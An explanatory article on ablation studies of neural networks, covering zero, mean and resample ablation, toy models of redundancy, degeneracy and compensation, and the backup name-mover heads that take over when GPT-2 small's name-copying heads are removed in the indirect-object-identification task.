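# Redundancy and compensation in neural networks after lesioning: what ablation studies show about distributed function

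## What it means to lesion a neural network

Ablation, also called lesioning by analogy with brain damage, means removing one part of a trained neural network and running the network without it to find out what that part did. The result is often puzzling, because the network can still do a job almost as well after losing a part that seemed, on other evidence, to do that job.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences that break off just before the final name. For example, if Mary and John have gone to a store and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Working backwards from the output, they found three small parts near the end of the network that pick out the right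 name and copy it to the answer. To their surprise, disabling all three at once reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5% on the scale they used. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw something similar in a model with 7 billion parameters, where removing one layer's contribution increased the contribution of a later layer.

### The parts of a transformer

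A neural network is a long calculation made up of simple units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total to produce its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The weights then stay fixed, but the activations still change with the input.

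GPT-2 and most language models since are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the description of this design that much later work uses. At each token's position there is a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in:

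new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

An attention layer consists of several attention heads. Each head gives a weight to every position up to and including the current one, and brings information from the heavily weighted positions to the current one. The heads in a layer run independently, and their outputs are added together. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a block of ordinary units that transforms each position's vector separately, without moving information between positions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and Wang and colleagues disabled three of them.

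Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can replace one term without changing the rest of the formula. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) therefore count anything that adds its output to the stream as a component, whether it is a layer, a head or a neuron. Other researchers also treat a direction in activation space, which is a fixed combination of many activations, as a component. Later layers take the altered sum as their input, however, so changing one term can change later terms. A component thus has a direct effect on the answer, through its own term, and a total effect, which also includes any changes in what later layers do.

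### Logits and the logit difference

The network rescales the final stream to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its logit, so a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

For a task with one right answer and one plausible wrong one, researchers usually report the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that this equals the logarithm of the odds between the two. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 on the Mary-and-John sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. A difference of zero means that the model gives both names the same probability, and a negative difference means that it gives the wrong name a higher one.

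The main advantage of the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is that it does not change when a component raises all logits equally, which has no effect on which answer the model ranks higher. Its drawback, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), is that it can grow because the wrong answer's logit fell, even though the right answer's did not rise.

The choice of measure can also change which part of a network looks important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the effects of replacing MLP outputs at different tokens of a factual prompt in GPT-2 XL. When the prompt was corrupted by swapping tokens, the effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When the prompt was corrupted with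 random noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token looked more important by probability and the middle tokens by logit difference.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A transformer has no blank value for a missing component, so the experimenter has to replace the component's output with something else. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define three common choices. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. In each case, the rest of the network runs as usual on the original text.

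*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Resample ablation keeps the average but replaces the varying part with one from another input, so later layers receive specific information that may well be wrong.

A toy network shows how much the three can differ. The network chooses between "Mary" and "John". One head writes 12 into the stream when the right answer is Mary and 8 when it is John, so its average over a balanced set of sentences is 10. A later layer subtracts a constant 10, and the remainder counts towards Mary if it is positive and towards John if it is negative. The rest of the network adds 1 in favour of the right name. On a Mary sentence, the logit difference is therefore (12 − 10) + 1 = 3. On a John sentence, the head's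 8 leaves −2, which counts as 2 towards John, so the logit difference is again 3.

| Ablation of the head | Value written in | Logit difference, Mary sentence | Logit difference, John sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 or 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | −9 | 11 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample, from a sentence with the other answer | 8 or 12 | −1 | −1 |

An experimenter who tested only Mary sentences would conclude from zero ablation that the head is indispensable, since the logit difference falls by 12. Mean ablation lowers the difference by 2, and the model still gives the right name. Resampling lowers it by 4 and flips the answer, but would have left the difference unchanged if the replacement had come from another Mary sentence. Because the result depends on which replacement is drawn, experimenters average over many replacements; McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts.

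Zero ablation even improves the score on the John sentences, from 3 to 11. Its average over the two kinds of sentence is 1, the same as for mean ablation, but the model is very confidently right on the John sentences and very confidently wrong on the others. All of this comes from the constant 10, which carries no information about who received the drink.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place zero, mean and resample ablation on one scale. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer. A dose of +1 means the component's normal value, −1 means its value on the partner, and 0 is the midpoint. In the toy network, mean ablation is a dose of 0, resampling from the partner is a dose of −1, and zero ablation is a dose of −5 on Mary sentences and +5 on John sentences. With real data, the dose depends on the prompts and differs from pair to pair.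 They stress that the experimenter does not choose it.

The same disagreements occur in real networks. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suspected that later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a built-in constant, so they switched to mean ablation. Averaging over the Mary-and-John sentences would have preserved the useful clue that one name occurs twice, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Rushing and Nanda give an example from the small model Pythia-160M in which zeroing a head could raise the right token's score even where the head's own output favoured that token.

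Li and Janson measured how much the choice of ablation method affects the measured damage across all the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, on the same name task. They compared other methods with optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. They attribute the excess damage to the replacement value, which can make the network treat one input as another or push it into a state that did not occur in training. By their figures, most of the damage measured in a typical ablation comes from the replacement value rather than the loss of the component.

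The choice of ablation method matters more in some experiments than in others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) first removed the components its method had identified as necessary for a prediction, and the results under zero, mean and resample ablation differed by at most seven percentage points. When it instead kept those components and ablated everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation, 5% under mean ablation and 3% under resample ablation.

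### Why ablation is attractive

Despite these complications, ablation is among the most widely used tools for studying the inside of a network, and some researchers have proposed it as the gold standard of evidence. It appeals partly because it resembles neuroscience, where researchers have long used lesions to connect parts of the brain with abilities. Artificial networks are far more convenient to experiment on, and the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages. An experimenter can record every neuron on millions of inputs without recording noise, and can return later to the same neurons, unchanged. Neuroscientists can temporarily silence or activate living neurons with light (optogenetics), but in an artificial network an experimenter can set any neuron to any value and edit individual connections too. Different laboratories can also study the same network, whereas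 no two animals have the same brain.

Exact repeatability matters most for lesion studies. The experimenter runs the intact network on a sentence, then runs it again on the same sentence with one component replaced. The weights are identical in both runs, so if the calculation involves no randomness, any difference between the runs comes from the replacement. There is no time between runs for healing or practice, which complicate the study of injured brains. Ablation is also easy to do in bulk, since testing every head of a model individually takes one evaluation per head.

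### Two everyday inferences from lesions

People who ablate a component usually want to draw one of two conclusions. The first is that the component produces a behaviour, because the behaviour broke when they removed it. In a typical example, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed from Llama-3.1-8B the five attention heads that its method ranked highest for mathematics. Performance on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, dropped by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, and performance on plain arithmetic dropped by 60.2% and 55.4%. Performance on general tasks fell by about 1%. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%, with a spread between trials almost as large, and had very little effect on other tasks. The natural interpretation is that the five chosen heads are responsible for the model's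 mathematical ability, and the similar results under both kinds of ablation make that interpretation more attractive.

Researchers also draw the converse inference, that if nothing breaks when a component is removed, the component does not matter. In 2019 Michel and colleagues switched off the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed very little. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts this result and describes zero ablation as a clear test of necessity. Engineers reason the same way when they prune a model, deleting heads of small measured importance to save computation. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) disputes this practice, which it says assumes that such heads are spare capacity the model never needed. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*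 (2024) found that mean ablation of the first layer's heads raised the average squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and concluded that those heads depend little on their input and are comparatively less useful.

By the converse inference, the three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output would be unimportant, because the model could do almost as well without them. Yet their direct contributions to the answer favour the right name more strongly than those of any other heads. A reader who knows how the rest of a network responds to a loss can interpret such a case, and can judge how much a lesion establishes about whether a component is responsible for a behaviour and which further lesion would test that claim.

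## Redundancy, degeneracy, distributed function and compensation told apart

When a network keeps working after losing a part, researchers may call the part redundant, call the function distributed, or say that the rest of the network compensated. These descriptions refer to different arrangements inside the network and lead to different predictions about the effect of a further lesion.

A function is distributed when many components each contribute part of it and none is enough alone. Redundancy means that more than one component can supply the same function, so losing one need not change the output. Degeneracy means that structurally different components can produce the same output, although their outputs may differ on other tasks. All three are properties of the intact network. Compensation happens only after damage, when a remaining part changes what it does in a way that offsets the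 loss. If the weights stay fixed, compensation can only happen within a run, because a later component receives an altered input. Researchers call this self-repair.

### Four toy networks

Four very small networks illustrate the differences. Each has two components, A and B, and outputs one number, the score for the right answer. B comes after A, so B's output can depend on A's. Removing a component sets its output to zero.

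| Network | Rule | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed | B's activity, intact | B's activity, A removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A = 0.5, B = 0.5; output A + B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Duplicates | A = 1, B = 1; output the larger of A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dormant backup | A = 1, B = 1 − A; output A + B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Suppressor | A = 1, B = −0.7A; output A + B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |

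The sum is the simplest case of a distributed function. Removing either component lowers the output by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 1, the total of the two separate losses. Single lesions are therefore a reasonable measure of what each component does.

In both the duplicates network and the dormant backup, lesioning A or B alone leaves the output unchanged, while lesioning both eliminates it, as with an OR gate. The two networks give the same output in all four conditions, so an experimenter who measures only the output cannot tell them apart by lesioning A, B or both. They differ in B's activity. In the duplicates network, B outputs 1 whether or not A is present. In the dormant backup, B is silent until A is lesioned, so only this network compensates for the loss, although both are redundant.

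In the suppressor network, A contributes 1 to the output and B subtracts 0.7, leaving 0.3. B's subtraction depends on A's contribution, so removing A eliminates both and the output falls by only 0.3, to 0. An experimenter who judged A by that loss would underestimate its contribution by more than two thirds. Removing B raises the output from 0.3 to 1, which could easily be mistaken for proof that B is a defect, but real language models contain attention heads that behave much like B.

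McGrath and colleagues used two related toy models to explain why a layer's contribution to the answer can differ so much from the effect of removing it. In both, a component *x* normally equals the input *u*, and the output is *y* = *x* + *f*, where *f* is the response of the rest of the network. They asked which responses would leave *y* unchanged when an experimenter sets *x* to zero. In the self-repair model, *f* is 0 when *x* equals *u*; otherwise *f* equals *u*. With an input of 1, this gives the same results as the dormant backup when *x* is intact or removed, but not when it is partly reduced. If *x* fell only to 0.5, *f* would jump to 1 and the output would rise to 1.5, whereas B in the dormant backup would rise to 0.5 and keep the output at 1. In the erasure model, *f* = −*x*, which is a suppressor at full strength, so the output is zero with or without the component.

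### Holding the rest of the network still

Recording B is one way to tell the networks apart. Another is to remove A twice, once with B held at its value in the intact network to measure A's direct effect, and once with B free to respond to measure A's total effect.

| Network | Change in output, B held | Change in output, B free | Offset by B's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
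| Duplicates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dormant backup | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suppressor | −1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair in language models in the same way, as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

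This measure correctly shows no self-repair in the duplicates network, since nothing in it changes. But A's direct effect is also zero, because B already supplies everything the output needs. An experimenter who relied on single lesions and direct effects would therefore wrongly conclude from both that neither A nor B does anything, and would discover the mistake only by lesioning A and B together.

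In the suppressor network, removing A reduces the output to zero. The output would have fallen to −0.7 if B had not changed, so B's response offsets 0.7 of the loss. Compensation can therefore occur in a network that loses all its output, and a network can also keep its full output without any compensation.

### Degeneracy and redundancy in biology

Biologists use "redundancy" in a narrower sense. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, reserve it for identical elements that perform the same function. When structurally different elements can perform the same function, they call this degeneracy. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, took the term from the immune system and the genetic code, in which several different three-letter sequences of DNA specify the same amino acid. They argued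 that degeneracy occurs throughout biology, from genes and cells to whole populations. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, remark that some researchers still treat the two words as interchangeable. In the broad sense, redundancy means that more than one component can supply a function, whether the components are identical or different.

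*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) describes the practical consequences of this distinction for the control of movement. Identical elements protect a system against the loss of one of them, but whatever disturbs one will disturb them all. Different elements can respond differently when conditions change, so a disturbance may knock out one and spare another. Paclet and Duprat cite a 2021 experiment by Powell and colleagues on the circuits that drive a crab's stomach. Two circuits that did the same job under normal conditions behaved differently under one disturbance, which strictly identical circuits could not have done, and remained indistinguishable under another.

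A single test therefore cannot show whether two components are interchangeable. Suppose two attention heads can each supply the right name in English sentences, but only one of them can do so in French. On English text, removing either head alone does not impair performance, so the two look like copies. The difference appears only when the experimenter repeats the lesions on French text. Paclet and Duprat therefore ask for more than a list of solutions that work. Their example is a 2004 study by Prinz and colleagues, who screened twenty million versions of a small rhythm-producing circuit from crustaceans and found that connection strengths spanning two orders of magnitude could give the same rhythm. The study showed that there were many solutions and how widely they differed, but not whether they were interchangeable, which depends on how they behave in conditions they were not selected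 for.

Machine-learning researchers have adopted a similar test. According to Paclet and Duprat, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained many recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back in as input) on the same task and measured how much the networks' responses varied on inputs unlike the training data. That kind of degeneracy exists between separate networks, each with its own solution, whereas a lesion study concerns degeneracy between components present together in one network.

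The word "structurally" is hard to apply in both fields. Paclet and Duprat point out that no two pools of motor neurons are identical. No two biological circuits have exactly the same parameters either, so on a strict reading almost everything in an animal would count as structurally different. Any two heads in a trained transformer also have different weights. If different weights were enough, every case of redundancy between heads would count as degeneracy, and distinguishing the two would be useless.

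Whether inputs count as redundant or degenerate also depends on the level of description. Paclet and Duprat discuss an illustration from a 2024 review by Albantakis and colleagues, in which one neuron receives input from four others. If each input is strong enough to make the neuron fire on its own, Albantakis and colleagues call the inputs redundant. If the inputs are weaker and unequal in strength, so that only certain combinations make the neuron fire, they call those combinations degenerate. Only the connection strengths differ between the two cases, so someone who counted only the cell bodies as structure would have to call the second arrangement redundant too.

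The line between redundancy and compensation can shift in the same way. The duplicates network has to compute the larger of A and B, which equals B + max(A − B, 0). A single ordinary unit can supply the second term. When A and B are both 1, the unit outputs 0. Its output stays at 0 if A is removed, but rises to 1 if B is removed, which makes up the loss. An experimenter who counts only A and B as components will report redundancy with no response, while one who also counts the unit will find a dormant backup for B. Researchers who claim compensation therefore have to specify which components they are referring to.

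### An information-theoretic measure

Tononi and colleagues avoided the problem of structure by defining redundancy and degeneracy through components' effects on a chosen output. Their measure uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. But mutual information is the same whether a neuron drives a movement, the movement drives the neuron or something else drives both. They therefore injected random noise into one group of components at a time and measured how much information the output carried about that group. Like a lesion, the noise is an intervention, so the resulting change in the output must come from the group that received it.

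Redundancy in this scheme is the sum of the information from each component alone, minus the information from the whole system. If each component affects the output independently, the two amounts are equal and redundancy is zero. Redundancy is high when each component alone conveys most of what the whole system conveys, because the sum is then much larger than the information from the whole system. Paclet and Duprat warn that the formula gives redundancy minus synergy, which is the information that appears only when components act together. A result of zero may mean that there is neither, or that the two cancel.

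Degeneracy takes groups of every size into account. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, give the formula for a system X of *n* components and an output O:

D = Σ [ average MI(X*ₖ*; O) − (*k*/*n*) × MI(X; O) ], summed over *k* = 1 to *n*

Here X*ₖ* is a group of *k* components, MI is mutual information measured under noise, and the average covers all groups of size *k*. The second term is the information a group would convey if information grew in proportion to group size. Degeneracy is high when groups of intermediate size convey much more than this.

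An idealised system of four components shows how the two quantities come apart. Suppose that any component alone conveys one unit of information.

| System | One component | Any two | Any three | All four | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent components | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Different components, any two sufficient | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

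The copies have the highest redundancy but not the highest degeneracy, because a second copy adds nothing to the first. The gap widens in larger systems. With ten components, copies have a degeneracy of 4.5, against 12.5 for a system in which any five components convey everything. Tononi and colleagues likewise found that degeneracy is low both in systems of independent elements and in purely redundant ones. With only two components, degeneracy is always exactly half the redundancy, so the formula could not have separated any of the toy networks described at the start of this discussion.

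Researchers have rarely applied the measure to large networks because the number of groups doubles with each added component. Albert and colleagues calculate that a network of 100 nodes can be split into two groups in more than 10³⁰ ways. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible groups. Albert and colleagues also object that the redundancy formula gives one number for the whole system and does not identify the redundant components, which someone planning a lesion would most like to know.

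Kocaoglu and Alexander tried the degeneracy measure on lesioned networks of ten nodes, each switched on or off by a logical rule applied to other nodes. As they cut more connections, measured degeneracy rose, as though damage had made the networks more robust. They traced the rise to nodes that had lost their connections and stayed in one state. A steady output looks the same whether a robust mechanism maintains it or the node has dropped out of the network. When they gave every node a 5% chance of flipping at random, measured degeneracy fell as the damage grew.

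They also found the strongest signs of degeneracy when they disturbed about half of the nodes in networks that already had some lesions. They suggest that alternative structures may stay hidden while most of the primary ones are intact. The dormant backup is hidden in the same way, since B's value to the network is not visible until A is gone. Kocaoglu and Alexander, however, define degeneracy in a way that implies components change roles after damage. It seems clearer to keep degeneracy separate from role change, because two different heads that both supply a name at all times are degenerate, and if one is lost, the other need not change.

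### How much can go without any response

The design of a residual network already makes it tolerant of missing layers. Consider two layers, *f* and *g*. In a plain chain the output is *g*(*f*(*x*)), and deleting *f* leaves *g* with an input it never received in training. In a residual network each layer adds its output to a running sum, so the output is

*x* + *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x* + *f*(*x*))

The input can reach the output along four routes: past both layers, through *f* only, through *g* only, or through both. Deleting *f* leaves *x* + *g*(*x*), which keeps two of the four. With *n* layers there are 2*ⁿ* routes, and deleting any one layer leaves half of them intact, even if no other layer takes over its function.

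If the routes that matter in a residual network are short, deleting one layer leaves far more than half of them intact. In a network of 50 layers, a route through 3 layers has a 94% chance of avoiding any given layer, while a route through 25 has a 50% chance. In 2016, Veit and colleagues deleted layers from trained image classifiers without retraining them. According to McGrath and colleagues' summary, this work showed that residual networks behave like a collection of shallower networks, that most of the effective routes are short, and that layers often do not depend on one another. Transformers are also residual networks, so they should share some of this tolerance to losing layers.

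McGrath and colleagues found signs of the same loose coupling in their language model. When they removed an attention layer, one later attention layer compensated (the Hydra effect of their title), but the contributions of the others hardly changed. They caution that the others may still have depended on the removed layer, because the compensating layer may also have replaced the features they needed.

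Removing attention heads has also often done little damage, as in Michel and colleagues' test of BERT and the removal of five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B. Both results fit passive redundancy, but they fit other explanations equally well because neither experiment shows what the remaining heads did before and after the lesion.

### Why a small loss does not show compensation

The removed component may have contributed little. If all 144 heads of GPT-2 small contributed equally to some answer, removing one would take away only about 0.7% of it, even if no other head changed its output. The function would be distributed, and neither redundancy nor compensation would be needed to explain the small loss. A component may also contribute nothing on the test inputs but be essential on others, like the head that alone could handle French.

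A coarse measure can also hide a large loss. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and nothing else contributes. Together they give "Mary" a probability of 99.8% against "John". Removing one head halves the logit difference, but the probability is still 95.3%, and the model still gives the right name. The heads look like duplicates when measured by accuracy, because either one is enough, even though each supplies half of the logit difference. This difficulty is hard to avoid in a transformer, because heads that write the same answer into the residual stream add to each other's effect. One of them is superfluous at the level of the logits only if a later component reads both and gives the same output when one is missing.

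To show compensation, an experimenter has to find a change in the remaining components. In the example from Rushing and Nanda, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowered the correct token's logit by 0.2, so self-repair was 0.3. If the head's direct effect had been 0.2, the same drop would have meant no self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues warn against the opposite error of treating a weak ablation effect as evidence that a component is unimportant. They apply this warning to earlier work, such as the 2018 study of single-unit removal by Morcos and colleagues. In their view, ablation studies need to examine what changes downstream as well as measure the total effect. They even suggest that the more important components may be the ones whose loss a network tolerates best.

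The 5% loss after removing the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small therefore has several possible explanations. Other heads might have been supplying the same name all along, might have started only when the three were removed, or might have stopped opposing the three heads' output. An experimenter can distinguish between these only by recording what the other heads write into the residual stream before and after the lesion, or by holding their outputs at the original values while the three heads are missing.

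## Backup heads in GPT-2 small: the first well-documented case

The three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small carry out only the last step of a longer calculation. Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification because the missing name is the verb's indirect object. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". They generated the sentences by filling 15 templates with names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a list of 20 common words.

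In every template, the right answer is the name that appears only once. A model can therefore succeed by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and giving the other. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads form a circuit that does roughly this.

### The circuit step by step

They found the circuit with a technique they named path patching. They replaced each head's output with its output on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names. The replacement could affect the logits directly or through MLP layers, but they held every other head at its original output, so the result was close to the head's direct effect. After finding the heads that act on the answer, they used the same technique to find the heads that influence those, and so on back to the early layers.

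The calculation begins at the second "John". Three duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before and where it occurred. Four induction heads supply much the same signal less directly. They attend to the word after the first "John" ("went"), which two previous-token heads have already marked as following "John". Induction heads usually help to continue a repeated phrase, so a second "John" makes another "went" more likely. Here, their output mainly indicates the position of the first "John".

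At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and move the signal to the final position. An attention head sets where it attends by comparing a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from each available position, the key. The S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name-copying heads, which makes the name-copying heads attend less to "John".

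Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the new outputs indicated the wrong position for the repeated name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. When they indicated the right position but the wrong name, it fell only to 1.77. When both were wrong, it fell to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

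The three name-copying heads, or name movers, then act at the same final position. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero). On average, they give 0.59 of their attention to "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

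Two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower those names' scores. Researchers now call this behaviour copy suppression. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the penalty for confident mistakes in training.

If the circuit relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model favour the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding the same sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%.

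### How the backup heads came to light

These classes contain 18 heads, with more than one in each. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign of redundancy and removed all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. When the logit difference fell by only 5%, they repeated the path patching in the damaged model. Several heads that had contributed slightly to the right answer before the removal were now the main contributors.

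"Interpretability in the Wild" uses the term "backup name movers" for the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2% after the name movers were removed. It describes this selection as arbitrary, and some S-inhibition heads also contributed to the answer after the removal. The negative name movers opposed the correct name less strongly, and head 10.7 began to favour it.

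The eight backup heads behaved differently from one another in the intact model. Four attended to "Mary" and copied it, much as the name movers do. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, and one mostly copied "John". The last attended to the second "John" and lowered its logit, which can raise the logit difference without copying "Mary".

Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Heads in one layer run independently, and the remaining name mover is in the next layer, so removing the name movers cannot change the output of 9.0 and 9.7. Their effect on the answer can grow only through changes in how later MLP layers and the final rescaling transform that output. The other six backup heads, in layers 10 and 11, receive altered input and can change their output in response.

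Wang and colleagues also removed heads one after another from the circuit, with every head outside it already ablated. Removing the three name movers in turn changed the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26, then to 1.91, and then back up to 2.11. They then removed six of the backup heads, and each removal lowered the logit difference further, until it reached 0.81. The total drop was 1.30 for the six backup heads and only 0.51 for the three name movers. This does not mean the backup heads are more important, because when heads can compensate for one another, most of the drop occurs when the last ones are removed.

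### The hand-off measured again

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with zero ablation and a single main template, using four samples of 96 sentences. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%, which is about twice the original percentage. The two experiments used different sentences and replacement values, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but in both the model kept most of its preference for the right name.

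They also added up what each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference, before and after the removal.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The removal took away 2.52, but the contributions of the remaining heads rose by 2.27, so the overall loss was small. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 before the removal, and they account for slightly less than half of the recovery. The rest came from the other 133 heads, which include the two negative name movers, so some of it may be weaker opposition from those two rather than extra copying.

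In the intact model, backup head 10.6 already gave 0.29 of its attention to the right name but contributed only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the removal, it contributed 0.21.

The backup heads respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the average size of the backup heads' outputs rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%, while the outputs of randomly chosen heads hardly changed. This fits the toy dormant backup better than the all-or-nothing self-repair model of McGrath and colleagues.

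To test whether the model needed this response, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backup heads at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. The backup heads' response therefore preserved some of the model's preference for the answer, but the model kept two thirds of its original preference without it.

### What the factor of 1.9 means

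Gong and colleagues then found that removing the three name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each head separately.

If the eleven heads' contributions were additive, the ratio would be 1. If the heads formed a chain in which every link was indispensable, removing any one would do all the damage, and the ratio would be well below 1. A ratio above 1 means that the heads compensate for one another, so removing one does less damage than it would if the others were missing too. Here the ratio is 1.9, so the damage from the single lesions adds up to only 53% of the damage from the joint lesion.

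A partial backup produces a ratio of about this size. Suppose A contributes 1 and B contributes 0.2, but B rises to 0.8 when A is missing. The intact output is 1.2. Removing A alone lowers it by 0.4 and removing B alone lowers it by 0.2, a total of 0.6. Removing both lowers it by 1.2, so the ratio is 2.

The evidence for compensation comes from the rise in the backup heads' contributions and from the further loss when Gong and colleagues held those heads fixed. The ratio cannot show whether any of the eleven heads responded, just as the output alone could not distinguish the toy duplicates from the dormant backup. If A and B each supply a fixed 0.75 and a later component caps their total at 1, the ratio is again 2.

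The same researchers built a search method for backup heads that uses joint lesions of this kind. They also searched the intact model for candidates, looking for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little to the answer. They found five. Three were on the original list of eight, but 11.1 and 11.6 were not, so that list is probably incomplete.

### Backup heads on ordinary text

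Rushing and Nanda ran the model on more general text and found that backup heads sometimes moved names even when nothing had been removed, so these heads do not act only as backups. When they fed the backup heads the earlier residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to move names too. This amounts to zeroing every layer in between. Rushing and Nanda give no figures for either observation, so it is unclear how often or how strongly backup heads do this.

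An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once, so the model could predict the tokens in the second half by copying from the first. Most of the name movers and backup heads raised the score of the correct next token, and the negative name movers lowered it. These sequences have no grammar and no indirect object, so the heads seem to do a general kind of copying that the name task also uses.

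"Backup" is therefore best understood as a role on one task rather than a type of head. The same head can be a backup on the Mary-and-John sentences, where the name movers do most of the copying, and a name mover on other text. An experimenter who started with different sentences might have swapped some of the labels. The backup behavior can also be explained without assuming that training set these heads aside in case others failed, although Wang and colleagues guessed that it was caused by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

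### A small model and a template task

GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The test sentences in these experiments are also far more uniform than ordinary text, and even on them the model's average score does not show where it fails. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tested the model on all 9 million sentences that fit one word order of the original templates and word lists, and found that it fails for a noticeable fraction of the names, including Lisa. A head's average role may therefore not describe what it does for a particular name.

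The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did well when they removed any one MLP layer after the first, but removing all of these layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. Removing them only one at a time would have made the later MLP layers seem to hardly matter.

The account is incomplete even for attention heads. If the 26 heads were the whole mechanism, removing some of them would have the same effect on the circuit alone as on the full model. This was roughly true when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest mismatch, the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, which made it hard to tell what was missing from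 the circuit.

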